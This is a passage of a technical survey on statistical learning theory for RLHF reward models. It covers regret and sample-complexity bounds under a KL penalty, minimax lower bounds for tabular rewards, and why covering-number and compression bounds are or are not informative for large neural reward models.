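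The example also shows that a bound that measures the class only by $\log N$ must contain some factor exponential in $\eta$. Suppose there are $K=e^\eta$ responses, so that $\log N=\eta$. The best policy then gives the good response about half the time, and a learner that has not found that response loses roughly $0.69/\eta$ per round. Finding it takes about $e^\eta/2$ rounds, so the regret is at least of order $e^\eta/\eta$. A gap remains between the factor $e^\eta$ here and the $e^{2\eta}$ in the theorem.

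### Greedy or optimistic?

Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller than the KL-UCB bound when

$$e^{2\eta}\log T<d_E.$$

If we also ignore $\log T$, an eluder dimension of 1,000 gives a break-even point of $\eta=\tfrac12\log1000\approx3.5$. Including $\log T$ lowers this to about 2.4 for 5,000 rounds and 2.1 for a million. For linear rewards with 1,000 features, $d_E$ itself grows with $\log T$, so 3.5 is closer to the right figure. The break-even point is not very sensitive to the class, since multiplying the eluder dimension by 1,000 adds only 3.5 to the break-even $\eta$. At $\eta=10$, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ is about 485 million.

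Wang and colleagues show that KL-UCB also has regret of order $\sqrt{T\,d_E\log(NT/\delta)}$, whatever the value of $\eta$. This third bound is the smallest of the three when the penalty is very weak. For an eluder dimension of 1,000, a class of 1,000 functions and a million rounds, that happens once $\eta$ exceeds about 6.5.

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on a synthetic problem with rating feedback, three prompts, three responses to each prompt and a class of five reward functions. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds at ten values of $\eta$ between 0.5 and 2,000, and averaged over 10 random seeds. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate $\eta$, and KL-UCB had lower regret when $\eta$ was large.

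The experiment uses only one small reward class, so it cannot test how regret grows with $\log N$ or the eluder dimension. The greedy bound is also vacuous at this scale. At $\eta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 28,700, while a learner that always followed the reference policy would have a regret of at most 312.

The experiment is more informative about the exponential factor. With nine prompt–response pairs and 5,000 rounds, the eluder dimension in the KL-UCB bound is at most about 75, so the greedy bound is smaller only up to $\eta\approx1.1$, again ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues do not state the value of $\eta$ at which KL-UCB overtakes greedy sampling. If greedy sampling keeps its advantage well above 1.1, then $e^{2\eta}$ overstates the harm from omitting the bonus on this problem.

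## Is dependence on the covering number unavoidable?

For some reward classes, every method needs a number of samples proportional to the metric entropy $\log N(\varepsilon)$. But many published bounds multiply the metric entropy by a coverage coefficient or an eluder dimension. For tables of rewards, this counts the same unknowns twice and makes the bounds too large by a factor of about the number of entries in the table.

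### Ruling out every method

Proving a lower bound on sample complexity requires showing that no method can succeed with fewer samples, whereas one working method is enough to prove an upper bound. The usual approach to a lower bound is to find many reward functions that produce nearly the same data but have different best policies. A learner that cannot tell these functions apart will output a policy that is poor for many of them.

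Fano's inequality turns this idea into a sample size. Suppose one of $V$ equally likely reward functions generates the data, and each sample adds at most $k$ to the KL divergence between the data distributions of any two of them. After $n$ samples, any guess about which function is the true one is wrong with probability at least

$$1-\frac{nk+\log2}{\log V}.$$

A reliable guess therefore needs at least about $(\log V)/k$ samples. If the $V$ functions form a packing nearly as large as possible, $\log V$ is close to the metric entropy. So metric entropy appears in lower bounds as well as upper bounds, provided that the functions in the packing also have different best policies.

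### Two responses to each of M prompts

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed two-stage sampling, prove their lower bound for ratings (Theorem 3.6) with a simple family of problems. There are $M$ equally common prompts with two responses each, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. For every prompt, one response has reward $\tfrac12+c$ and the other has reward $\tfrac12$. The better response can be either one, independently for each prompt, so the class contains $2^M$ reward functions. Any two of them differ by $c$ somewhere. At any radius below $c/2$, the covering number is therefore $2^M$, and

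$$\log N(\varepsilon)=M\log2.$$

Suppose two of these functions disagree only about one prompt $x_0$. Each rating is a yes-or-no answer, and the reward is the probability of "yes", so only ratings for $x_0$ can help to tell the functions apart. Each such rating adds at most $16c^2$ to the KL divergence, and about $T/M$ of the first $T$ ratings are for $x_0$. Pinsker's inequality limits how much an event's probability can differ between two distributions with a small KL divergence. Therefore, unless $T$ is at least of order $M/c^2$, every event has nearly the same probability under both functions, including the event that the learner's final policy favours the first response to $x_0$.

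Averaged over the whole class, the learner fails to favour the better response to a given prompt with probability at least

$$\frac12-c\sqrt{\frac{2T}M}.$$

The learner gains nothing by choosing which of the two responses to rate, because rating either one gives the same information, and the learner cannot choose the prompts.

The next step is to work out what such a failure costs. By the earlier KL formula for the suboptimality gap, a policy that gives the better response at most half of the probability has a gap on that prompt of at least

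$$\frac1{2\eta}\log\frac{2+e^{\eta c}+e^{-\eta c}}4\approx\frac{\eta c^2}8,$$

where the approximation holds when $\eta c$ is small.

The proof is free to choose the reward difference $c$. A large difference is easy to detect and a small one costs little to miss, so the hardest value is in between. For a target gap $\epsilon$ below $1/(64\eta)$, Zhao and colleagues set $c=8\sqrt{\epsilon/\eta}$, which makes each failure cost about $8\epsilon$. To bring its average gap down to $\epsilon$, the learner then has to get most prompts right, and this takes

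$$T\ge\frac{\eta M}{2048\,\epsilon}$$

ratings. Since $M$ is proportional to $\log N(\varepsilon)$, the requirement is of order $\eta\log N/\epsilon$.

If the penalty is weaker, so that $\epsilon\ge1/(64\eta)$, the cost of a failure is proportional to $c$ instead of $c^2$. The proof then uses $c=64\epsilon$ and gets a requirement of order $\log N/\epsilon^2$. The theorem combines the two cases for $\eta>4$ and $\epsilon<1/256$: any algorithm needs a number of ratings of order

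$$\min\left\{\frac\eta\epsilon,\ \frac1{\epsilon^2}\right\}\log N(\epsilon).$$

The last line of the printed proof says that $N=M$, but the class has $2^M$ members, and the theorem's logarithm is correct only with $N=2^M$. The theorem also gives the coverage coefficient $D^2$ as $O(N)$, but in this family it is exactly $M$, which is of order $\log N$. Correcting the coefficient makes the result stronger, because it shows that the problem is hard even when the reference policy covers the responses about as well as it can.

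For comparisons, Theorem 4.6 uses the same family with rewards of $c$ and 0. The better response wins with probability $\sigma(c)$, and each comparison for $x_0$ adds $c\tanh(c/2)$, or at most $c^2/2$, to the KL divergence. The resulting bound has the same order as the one for ratings. It does not contain the factor $e^B$ from the upper bound, because $c$ is below one quarter and no response wins more than 57% of the time. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

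These lower bounds match only the scaling of the $1/\epsilon$ term in two-stage sampling. With 1,000 prompts, $\eta=10$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the lower bound is about 4,900 ratings, or five per prompt. With the same values and $\delta=0.05$, the constants in the upper bound's proof give about 16 billion ratings for the second batch alone.

### Classes that are large but easy

Theorem 3.6 proves that some class with metric entropy $\log N$ is this hard to learn, but not every class of that size is. Suppose the learner knows the difference in reward between the two responses to each prompt $x$, but not a shift $h(x)$, either 0 or one half, that is added to both rewards. With $M$ prompts there are again $2^M$ reward functions, and the metric entropy is $M\log2$ at any radius below one quarter. But all $2^M$ functions have the same optimal KL-regularised policy, because the shift doesn't affect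 it, so the learner needs no data.

The sup norm counts every difference between two reward functions, even one that doesn't affect the best policy, so metric entropy alone cannot give a lower bound for an arbitrary class. Related objectives also still lack results that describe the difficulty of general classes. For the forward KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\eta SA/\epsilon$ in the tabular case with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses per prompt, but leave open fast-rate lower bounds in terms of the complexity of a general class.

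### Counting the same unknowns twice

Tables of rewards give the clearest evidence that the general upper bounds are loose. KL-PCB, the pessimistic algorithm for fixed datasets, needs on the order of $\eta D_*^2\log N/\epsilon$ ratings for a general class. In a table, the metric entropy $\log N$ is about $SA$, apart from a logarithm. The coverage coefficient $D_*^2$ can be as large as $SAC$, where $C$ is the probability ratio written $C_*$ earlier. The general bound is then of order

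$$\frac{\eta S^2A^2C}\epsilon.$$

Ji and colleagues show that a tabular version of KL-PCB needs only about $\eta SAC/\epsilon$ ratings, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The table gives the three orders, without constants or logarithms, for $S=100$, $A=10$, $C=5$, $\eta=10$ and a target gap of 0.01.

| Result for tables | Order | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier lower bound | $\eta SC/\epsilon$ | 500,000 |
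| Optimal rate | $\eta SAC/\epsilon$ | 5 million |
| General upper bound | $\eta S^2A^2C/\epsilon$ | 5 billion |

The general bound is 1,000 times too large, which is the number of entries in the table.

The reason is the size of the penalty that KL-PCB subtracts for uncertainty. Suppose each of the 1,000 entries has 100 ratings, with noise of variance 1. The average rating for an entry then has a typical error of 0.1. The squared errors, summed over all 100,000 ratings, total about $100{,}000\times0.01=1{,}000$. The covering argument bounds this total, and $\log N$ is the right order for the bound.

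However, the covering argument does not show how the total squared error is spread over the entries. To be safe for every function in the class, the general algorithm must allow for all of it falling on one entry. A total of 1,000 over that entry's 100 ratings would mean an error of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Rewards only run from 0 to 1, so a penalty this large makes the estimate useless. In reality, the noise in different entries is independent, and each entry gets about a thousandth of the total.

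The adapted algorithm treats each entry separately. It averages the ratings for a prompt–response pair and subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\log(2SA/\delta)}{n(x,a)}},$$

where $n(x,a)$ is the number of ratings for that pair. If there are none, it sets the estimate to 0 and the penalty to 1. The union bound now has to cover only $SA$ events, one for each average, and not every function in a cover. Its cost is $\log(SA)$ instead of roughly $SA$. The rest of the proof is the same as for the general algorithm, and adding up the squared penalties over the table gives a gap of order $\eta SAC/n$ apart from logarithms.

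For the example in the table with $\delta=0.05$, constants and logarithms reduce the improvement from a factor of 1,000 to about 275. The tabular proof for the adapted algorithm guarantees the target at about 72 billion ratings, and the general proof at about 20 trillion. The improvement shrinks mainly because the tabular proof contains $\log^2(2SA/\delta)$, which is about 112.

Two-stage sampling double-counts $SA$ only in its first batch. Its sample size is of order $(\eta^2D^2+\eta/\epsilon)\log N$. For a table, the $1/\epsilon$ term becomes $\eta SA/\epsilon$, which has only one factor of $SA$, but the first batch is still at least of order $\eta^2S^2A^2$ because $D^2$ is at least $SA$.

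### Why the earlier lower bound was too low

Writing a lower bound in terms of $\log N$ can hide which problems it applies to. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced KL-PCB, state the earlier lower bound in the table as $\eta C\log N/\epsilon$. Their proof uses only problems with two responses per prompt, where $\log N$ is proportional to $S$, so it establishes only $\eta SC/\epsilon$. This is too low by a factor of $A$, although substituting the metric entropy of a tabular reward class, about $SA$, into the stated bound would seem to give the optimal rate.

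Adding more responses to the two-response problem doesn't recover the missing factor. Suppose there is one prompt, the reference policy gives all $A$ responses equal probability, and the learner is unsure of only one response's reward, which can take two values $\Delta$ apart. Under a strong KL penalty, every good policy stays close to the reference policy and gives that response a probability of about $1/A$. The loss from a mistake about its reward is only about $\eta\Delta^2/A$. The response gets about $n/A$ ratings, so the learner cannot detect a difference of order $\Delta=\sqrt{A/n}$, and the resulting loss is of order $\eta/n$.

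Ji and colleagues instead make a constant fraction of the responses uncertain at once. Each of these has a reward of either $\tfrac12+\Delta$ or $\tfrac12-\Delta$, with $\Delta$ again of order $\sqrt{A/n}$. The learner gets a constant fraction of them wrong, and the costs add up:

$$A\times\frac{\eta\Delta^2}A=\eta\Delta^2\approx\frac{\eta A}n.$$

With $S$ prompts, each prompt gets only $n/S$ of the ratings, which contributes a factor of $S$. The factor of $C$ comes from making the uncertain responses rare. The reference policy gives them a total probability of $1/C$ and puts the rest on one extra response with a slightly lower reward. That reward is just low enough that the best policy gives the uncertain responses about half of its probability, so they matter as much as before even though the learner sees them less often.

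The proof then applies Fano's inequality. Ji and colleagues select a set of patterns of high and low rewards in which any two patterns differ on a constant fraction of the table. For more than 64 responses per prompt, the logarithm of the number of patterns is at least $SA/96$, while the KL divergence between the data distributions of any two is at most $SA/(192\log A)$. The data therefore provide less than an eighth of the information needed to identify the pattern. For 64 or fewer responses, $A$ is bounded by a constant, so the earlier two-response construction is enough. The lower bound on the gap is of order $\eta SAC/(n\log A)$.

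For tables, the dependence on metric entropy is unavoidable. The optimal sample size is $\eta C\log N/\epsilon$ up to logarithms, with the number of unknowns appearing once. But this formula cannot be optimal for every class. In the earlier linear example with three responses, $C$ was about 501 while $D_*^2$ stayed near 3, so KL-PCB's general bound was far below $\eta C\log N/\epsilon$.

### Weak penalties and several good responses

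The fast rate applies only when $\eta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{n/(SAC)}$. For larger $\eta$, Ji and colleagues show that the optimal gap is of order $\sqrt{SAC/n}$, up to logarithms. The same adapted KL-PCB algorithm achieves both rates, so in the tabular setting it is minimax optimal up to logarithms at any penalty strength.

The factor of $A$ appears here because the KL penalty changes the value of $C$. Without the penalty, the optimal gap is only of order $\sqrt{SC/n}$, so the extra factor is surprising when the penalty is too weak to affect the rewards a policy earns.

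Suppose one prompt has 30 responses, 10 of which are equally good and better than the rest, and the reference policy gives every response the same probability. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives one particular good response is optimal, and it has $C=30$. With even a tiny penalty, the only optimal policy divides its probability equally among the 10 good responses, and it has $C=3$. Identifying a good response is still about as hard, but $C$ no longer reflects that difficulty, so the formula needs a separate factor of $A$.

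Ji and colleagues prove the lower bound by pairing problems that differ in two places: a response that is good in one problem is bad in the other, and vice versa. If the difference in reward is of order $\sqrt{A/n}$, the data look almost the same in both problems, and the learner picks the response with similar probability in each. It therefore picks a bad response about as often as chance would suggest. If $G$ of the $A$ responses are good, the expected loss is of order

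$$\frac{A-G}A\sqrt{\frac An}.$$

With more good responses, $C=A/G$ is smaller but the learner makes fewer mistakes. The best balance for the lower bound is $G=A/3$, as in the example, which gives a loss of order $\sqrt{A/n}$ while $C$ is only 3.

### The same gap in online learning

Online learning has a similar problem. For a single prompt with $K$ possible responses, the general regret bound for KL-UCB is the product of $\eta$, the eluder dimension and the metric entropy. The last two are each of order $K\log T$, so the bound is of order $\eta K^2\log^2T$. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to $\eta K\log^2T$. For 1,000 responses, this again improves the bound by a factor of 1,000.

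As in the offline case, their version of KL-UCB calculates the uncertainty bonus separately for each response. The squared bonus is proportional to $\log(TK/\delta)$ divided by the number of times the learner has tried the response. Over repeated tries, the reciprocals of these counts add up to about $\log T$ for each response and $K\log T$ in total. The numerator contributes the other factor of $\log T$.

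The regret depends on the average bonus under the learner's policy, but the sum above uses the responses the learner drew. A standard concentration inequality would allow the two to differ by about $\sqrt T$, much more than the bound itself. Ji and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the difference because most bonuses are tiny after many rounds and so have little variance.

They also prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to

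$$\eta K\log\frac T{\eta^2K}$$

whenever $\eta\le\sqrt{T/K}$. After $t$ rounds, the hardest rewards to learn differ by about $\sqrt{K/t}$, and the gap in that round is of order $\eta K/t$. Adding this up over the rounds gives the logarithm. But the hardest difference shrinks as $t$ grows, and the rewards in a single problem cannot change over time. The proof therefore draws the rewards at random from a continuous interval, which contains pairs at every small distance, so the same random problem is hard in every round. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of $\log T$, which Ji and colleagues suspect comes from requiring the upper bound to hold with high probability in all rounds. For weaker penalties, the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms.

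In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, the highest regret over many sizes of reward difference grew like $\sqrt T$ without a penalty. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, and it slowed more when the penalty was stronger, as the theory predicts. The number of responses was the same throughout, so the simulations do not test whether regret grows with $K$ or with $K^2$.

### When both factors are necessary

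A bound that multiplies two measures of size can still be nearly optimal. Chen and colleagues' regret bound for linear preferences with $d$ features also multiplies the eluder dimension by the metric entropy, and its order, $d\sqrt T$, is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

Noise in one entry of a table doesn't affect the others, but in a linear class the errors in all $d$ weights can add up on a response whose features line up with them. If there are responses with features in every direction, such a response always exists, and its squared error is about $d$ times what is typical for an equally well-covered response. A penalty or bonus that has to hold for all responses must then be large enough for this case, as the covering argument assumes.

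Language models are somewhere between these extremes, because their responses share features but those features do not cover every direction. For KL-regularised learning from a fixed dataset, Ji and colleagues leave linear and general reward classes to future work, so it is not known how much of the product $D_*^2\log N$ is necessary for these classes.

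## Are the bounds informative for large neural reward models?

The covering bound is vacuous for a reward model with 7 billion trained weights. It would take about 10,000 times as many comparisons as one of the largest published training sets contains for the bound to improve on guessing. The bound is informative when developers train only a final linear layer. Compression bounds, which depend on how short a description of the trained model can be, are informative for some much larger models, but nobody appears to have calculated one for a reward model trained on comparisons.

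### Comparing the bound with real datasets

This calculation assumes weights stored in 16 bits, which makes the reward class $R$ finite and removes the need to choose a covering radius. It measures error in choice probabilities, which avoids the factor $\kappa$. The earlier bound for maximum likelihood over a finite class limits the squared Hellinger distance between fitted and true choice probabilities to $2\log(|R|/\delta)/n$. A learner that ignores the data and predicts 50% for every comparison has a squared distance of at most $2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$, so the bound is vacuous until $n$ exceeds about $3.4\log|R|$. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 in the choice probabilities requires $200\log|R|$ comparisons under this bound.

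*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 72 billion weights on 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Many datasets are much smaller. The model card for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* lists versions fine-tuned on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs.

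The table uses the three ways of training a reward model described earlier: training all the weights, training low-rank adapters on two matrices in each of 32 layers, and training a linear head on 4,096 frozen features.

| Trained numbers | $\log\lvert R\rvert$ | Comparisons to beat guessing | Comparisons for a typical error of 0.1 | Bound at 26 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (all weights) | 78 billion | 265 billion | 16 trillion | 6,000 |
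| 4.2 million (adapters) | 47 million | 159 million | 9.3 billion | 3.6 |
| 4,096 (linear head) | 45,000 | 155,000 | 9.1 million | 0.0035 |

The squared Hellinger distance is at most 2, so the first two bounds in the last column are vacuous. For the full network, using the Lipschitz cover instead of counting 16-bit values would raise the figure from 265 billion to about 7 trillion.

Better constants would not make the bound in the first row informative. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, and the whole dataset provides at most 26 million bits. That is far less than the 112 billion bits needed to specify 7 billion weights at 16 bits each.

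For the linear head, 26 million comparisons guarantee a typical error of at most 0.06 in the choice probabilities. If rewards run from 0 to 5, this bounds the mean squared error in reward differences by 2.6, compared with 25 for guessing that all responses are equally good. The guarantee assumes that the preference data were not used to train the frozen features and that the true reward is a linear function of those features.

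Even for the simplest class, the bound on the reward is useful but the bound on the trained policy is not. Two-stage sampling needs on the order of $e^B(\eta^2D^2+\eta/\epsilon)\log|R|$ comparisons, and $D^2$ is at least 4,096 if the features vary in every direction. With $\eta=1$, $B=1$ and a target gap of 0.01, that is about 520 million comparisons ignoring constant factors, or 20 times the 26 million.

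### Networks can fit random labels

A different method of counting would not help the full network either. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary networks on a standard image dataset with randomized labels. The networks reached zero training error but did no better than chance on new images, because the labels had no pattern to learn. The same architectures trained on the correct labels classified new images well.

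Suppose a reward class can likewise fit every possible pattern of winners in $n$ comparisons, with reward differences of at least $\gamma$. There are $2^n$ patterns. Two functions that fit different patterns disagree about the winner of some comparison, so their reward differences are at least $2\gamma$ apart there, and the functions themselves differ by at least $\gamma$ on one of the two responses. No function in a cover of radius below $\gamma/2$ can be close to both. So $\log N(\varepsilon)\ge n\log2$, and the bound is at least

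$$\frac{2\,n\log 2}{n}=2\log2\approx1.39,$$

which is worse than guessing. This holds for any $n$ at which the class can still fit every pattern.

The bound is vacuous because the class contains so many reward functions, not because the proof is loose. In the lower bound by Zhao and colleagues, either response to each of $M$ prompts can be the better one, independently of the other prompts. If a network can represent every such pattern, no method can learn every reward function in its class from far fewer than $M$ comparisons. A vacuous bound is then accurate for the worst reward function in the class. People's preferences are much more regular than that, but the theorem doesn't account for this unless the class is restricted to reward functions with that regularity.

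The random-label experiments show that a bound depending only on the function class cannot explain why these networks generalise, but they do not rule out bounds that depend on the data or on the function that training finds. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) cites these experiments when it describes classical bounds as often vacuous for language models, and it attributes the problem largely to the number of parameters.

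### Restricting attention to the functions that training finds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* that covering only the functions that gradient descent produces on realistic data can also fail to fix the problem. Uniform convergence means that, on a typical dataset, every function considered has a training error close to its true error.

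The simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input combines a weak signal, which determines the label, with many coordinates of random noise. Training produces a weight vector that is roughly the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Suppose the signal contributes 4 to the score of the correct label, and the noise in a training input contributes another 32 because the weights contain that same noise. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the weights and contributes almost nothing, so the score is about 4 and the classifier is right.

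If we reverse the noise in every training input, the score becomes $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong. The noise is equally likely to point in either direction, so the reversed dataset is as typical as the original. For a typical dataset, training on the reversed version can therefore produce a function that has almost no true error but gets every input in the original dataset wrong. Any uniform bound on the difference between true error and error on the dataset must then be close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a wide neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

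This result is less damaging to the theorems about reward learning than it first appears, because their proofs need only one direction of uniform convergence, that a reward function with a large true error also fits the data badly. The functions in the example violate the other direction, since they are accurate but fit some typical dataset badly. However, it is hard to restrict the one-sided argument to trained functions, because one would first have to show that training never produces an inaccurate function that fits the data.

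Later work recovered useful bounds for examples of this kind. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) compares the trained classifier with a related surrogate from a class where uniform convergence holds. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a linear regression problem in which uniform convergence fails over the class of all small-norm functions but works over those that also fit the data perfectly. Both papers analyze simple models, and neither gives a numerical bound for a large network.

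### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

Norm-based covers address the random-label problem by making the bound depend on the size of the trained weights. Bartlett and colleagues found that the quantities in their bound were larger for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on real labels, as a good complexity measure should be.

Whether this helps a deep reward model depends on how much each layer stretches its input. For 32 layers of width 4,096, a radius of 0.1, and a distance of $b_i=1$ between each layer and its pretrained weights, their formula bounds the metric entropy by 57 million if no layer stretches its input. That is about 1,400 times smaller than the count for 7 billion 16-bit weights. But the stretching factors multiply, so a 12% stretch per layer removes this advantage, and if each layer doubles the length of its input, the bound is about $2.6\times10^{26}$.

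With lighter fine-tuning ($b_i=0.1$) and no stretching, the bound falls by another factor of 100, to 570,000, which would be small enough for existing datasets. These figures are for fully connected networks and for average distance on the data, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from a transformer.

Nagarajan and Kolter also reported experiments in which the norms grew with the number of training examples, fast enough that norm-based bounds rose while the measured test error fell. No published study appears to have calculated a norm-based bound for a large trained reward model.

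### Describing the trained model briefly

Compression bounds keep the union bound but stop treating all functions equally. Before seeing the data, assign a binary code to every model that training might produce, such that no code is the beginning of another. If $|h|$ is the length in bits of the code for model $h$, the numbers $2^{-|h|}$ then add up to at most one. A union bound can therefore allow each model a failure probability of $\delta2^{-|h|}$. For an error rate between 0 and 1, it follows with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every model satisfies

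$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{|h|\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound depends on the code length of a single model instead of the metric entropy of the class. The class can contain functions that fit random labels without affecting the bound, as long as the trained model has a short code. A frozen pretrained model adds nothing to the code length if the developer fixed it before collecting the data.

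*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces informative bounds for neural networks back to Dziugaite and Roy in 2017. By 2022, researchers could guarantee an error rate of at most 40.9% for an image classifier on ImageNet, and later work proved informative bounds for language models as large as LLaMA 2.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, obtained the best bounds so far for language models with around a billion weights. A student model generates candidate batches of training data, and a teacher model trained on real text picks which ones the student trains on. The code records only those choices, so it is short when teacher and student nearly agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code takes close to one bit per weight, and less as models grow. The resulting bound is better than one based on 4-bit quantisation (storing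 each weight in 4 bits), even assuming quantisation loses no accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss, even though the number of weights rose by two orders of magnitude. Counting weights would suggest that larger models need more bits.

Reward models have far less data per weight. With 26 million comparisons and 8 billion weights, there is one comparison for about every 300 weights, so a description that used even one bit per weight would be far too long for an informative bound. The requential method also requires a model that can generate its own training data, whereas an ordinary reward model only assigns scores. A bound for a reward model has to use a description of only the change that fine-tuning makes to a pretrained model.

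Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, computed generalisation bounds for safety judges, which are models that classify a response to a prompt as safe or unsafe. They tested five judges with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights on four datasets with between 792 and about 300,000 examples. Standard low-rank adapters gave vacuous bounds in every case. On the largest dataset, describing the adapters took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

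The LoRA-GT adapter trains only a few numbers per layer and stores them with a single shared scale. The smallest version for an 8-billion-weight model takes 80 bits: 2 for each of 32 layers and 16 for the scale. On the largest dataset, the upper bounds on LoRA-GT's error rate ranged from 0.169 to 0.226. Such a small change works because the models could already judge safety before fine-tuning, and the bound adds no penalty for that ability.

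Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, directly bounded the performance of trained policies on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. They compressed the change from fine-tuning into a very small adapter and guaranteed accuracies within 6–11% of those they measured. Because the checker scores the trained policy's own answers, the proof needs neither a reward model nor a coverage coefficient. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) does use a learned reward model but holds it fixed, so its main bound treats the policy as what is being learned.

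The safety judges are the closest published case to a reward model. The formula above gives an idea of what is possible for comparisons. Suppose a standard adapter that takes 0.8 million bits to describe picks the wrong response in 20% of 26 million training comparisons. Its error rate on new comparisons would be guaranteed to be at most about 30%, which is informative because guessing has an error rate of 50%. For an adapter of 28 million bits with the same training error, the bound would be 81%.

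Such a guarantee would still be weaker than an informative covering bound. It assumes independent samples, but Liu and colleagues used earlier reward models to select and correct pairs. It also covers only comparisons like those in the training data. Lamb and colleagues note that their guarantees no longer hold if the model whose responses the judge evaluates changes, and RLHF is meant to change that model.

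### How reward models improve in practice

If a reward class has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true reward, ten times as many comparisons reduce the bound on the squared error about tenfold. Recent experiments do not show improvement that fast, though few of them measure squared error.

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained reward models to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. The models came in five sizes, from 50 million to a billion weights, and their loss on held-out data fell as $W^{-0.0425}$, where $W$ is the number of weights. At that rate, a model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower, and halving the loss would take a model 12 million times larger.

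The fitted exponent can be roughly compared with the earlier rate at which networks approximate smooth functions, a squared error of about $W^{-2/p}$. Setting $2/p=0.0425$ gives $p\approx47$, a very rich class. With the same $p$ in the critical-radius equation, ten times as much data would reduce the squared error by only 9%. But the measured loss includes uncertainty that no model can remove, so the avoidable part may fall much faster than the fitted exponent suggests.

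The effect of more training data depends on the test. Wang and colleagues found that on adversarial tests, which include responses that are well written but wrong or off topic, test loss fell as a power law in the number of training comparisons. On tests with objectively correct answers, larger models showed this pattern on more benchmarks than smaller models did. On tests of subjective preferences, there was no clear trend. They attribute the lack of a trend to averaging over many aspects of a response, some of which improve with scale while others get worse.

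The quality of the comparisons can matter more than their number. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on their initial reward model. With curated data, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-weight model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The bounds treat every comparison as an independent draw from the same Bradley–Terry model, so they cannot account for differences in quality. They also leave out other sources of information. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* reports steady benchmark gains from training reward models on web text with no human labels.

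*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much a policy gains from more comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion weights stood in for people and labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and each then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward achieved with any amount of selection grew like $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt n$. If the fit continues, increasing $n$ from 300,000 to 3 million would add about 30% of the gain between 600 and 300,000.

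This does not contradict the $1/n$ rate. The theorems fix the strength of the KL penalty and bound the distance to the best policy at that strength, so the policy's score levels off. Aouad and colleagues let the optimisation strengthen as the reward model improves, and their theory assumes normally distributed rewards, which have no upper limit. All four curves they compared keep rising, so the experiment did not test a curve that levels off as the covering theorems imply.

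### Larger classes and realisability

All the bounds in the table assume that the class contains the true reward. A linear head on frozen features is much less likely to satisfy this than a fully trained network. If the closest function in the class has a mean squared error of $A$, the total error is at most of order

$$A+\frac{\log N}{n}.$$

Enlarging the class reduces $A$ and increases $\log N$. With 26 million comparisons, the $\log N$ term is negligible for the linear head and very large for the full network, so choosing a class by minimising this bound would mean choosing the head.

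Developers generally do the opposite, and the results support them. Liu and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen3 family on the same 26 million pairs:

| Weights | $\log\lvert R\rvert$ at 16 bits | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6.7 billion | 70.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 19 billion | 75.2 |
| 4 billion | 44 billion | 77.8 |
| 8 billion | 89 billion | 79.3 |

Better approximation or better pretraining outweighs any increase in estimation error from the extra weights. The experiment cannot separate these two benefits, because a larger pretrained model also starts with better features. Either way, the number of weights greatly overstates how much a larger model increases estimation error.

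If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, no class of reward functions is large enough to fit the preferences. Suppose half of the raters assign rewards of 3, 0 and 0 to responses A, B and C, while the other half assign 3, 3 and 0, and each half chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Overall, raters prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, they would then prefer A to C 88% of the time, but both groups do so 95% of the time, so no single reward function fits all three percentages. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also questions whether a meaningful numerical reward exists when people provide only comparisons. It proposes judging a reward model by how often it picks the wrong winner.

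### Which conclusions survive

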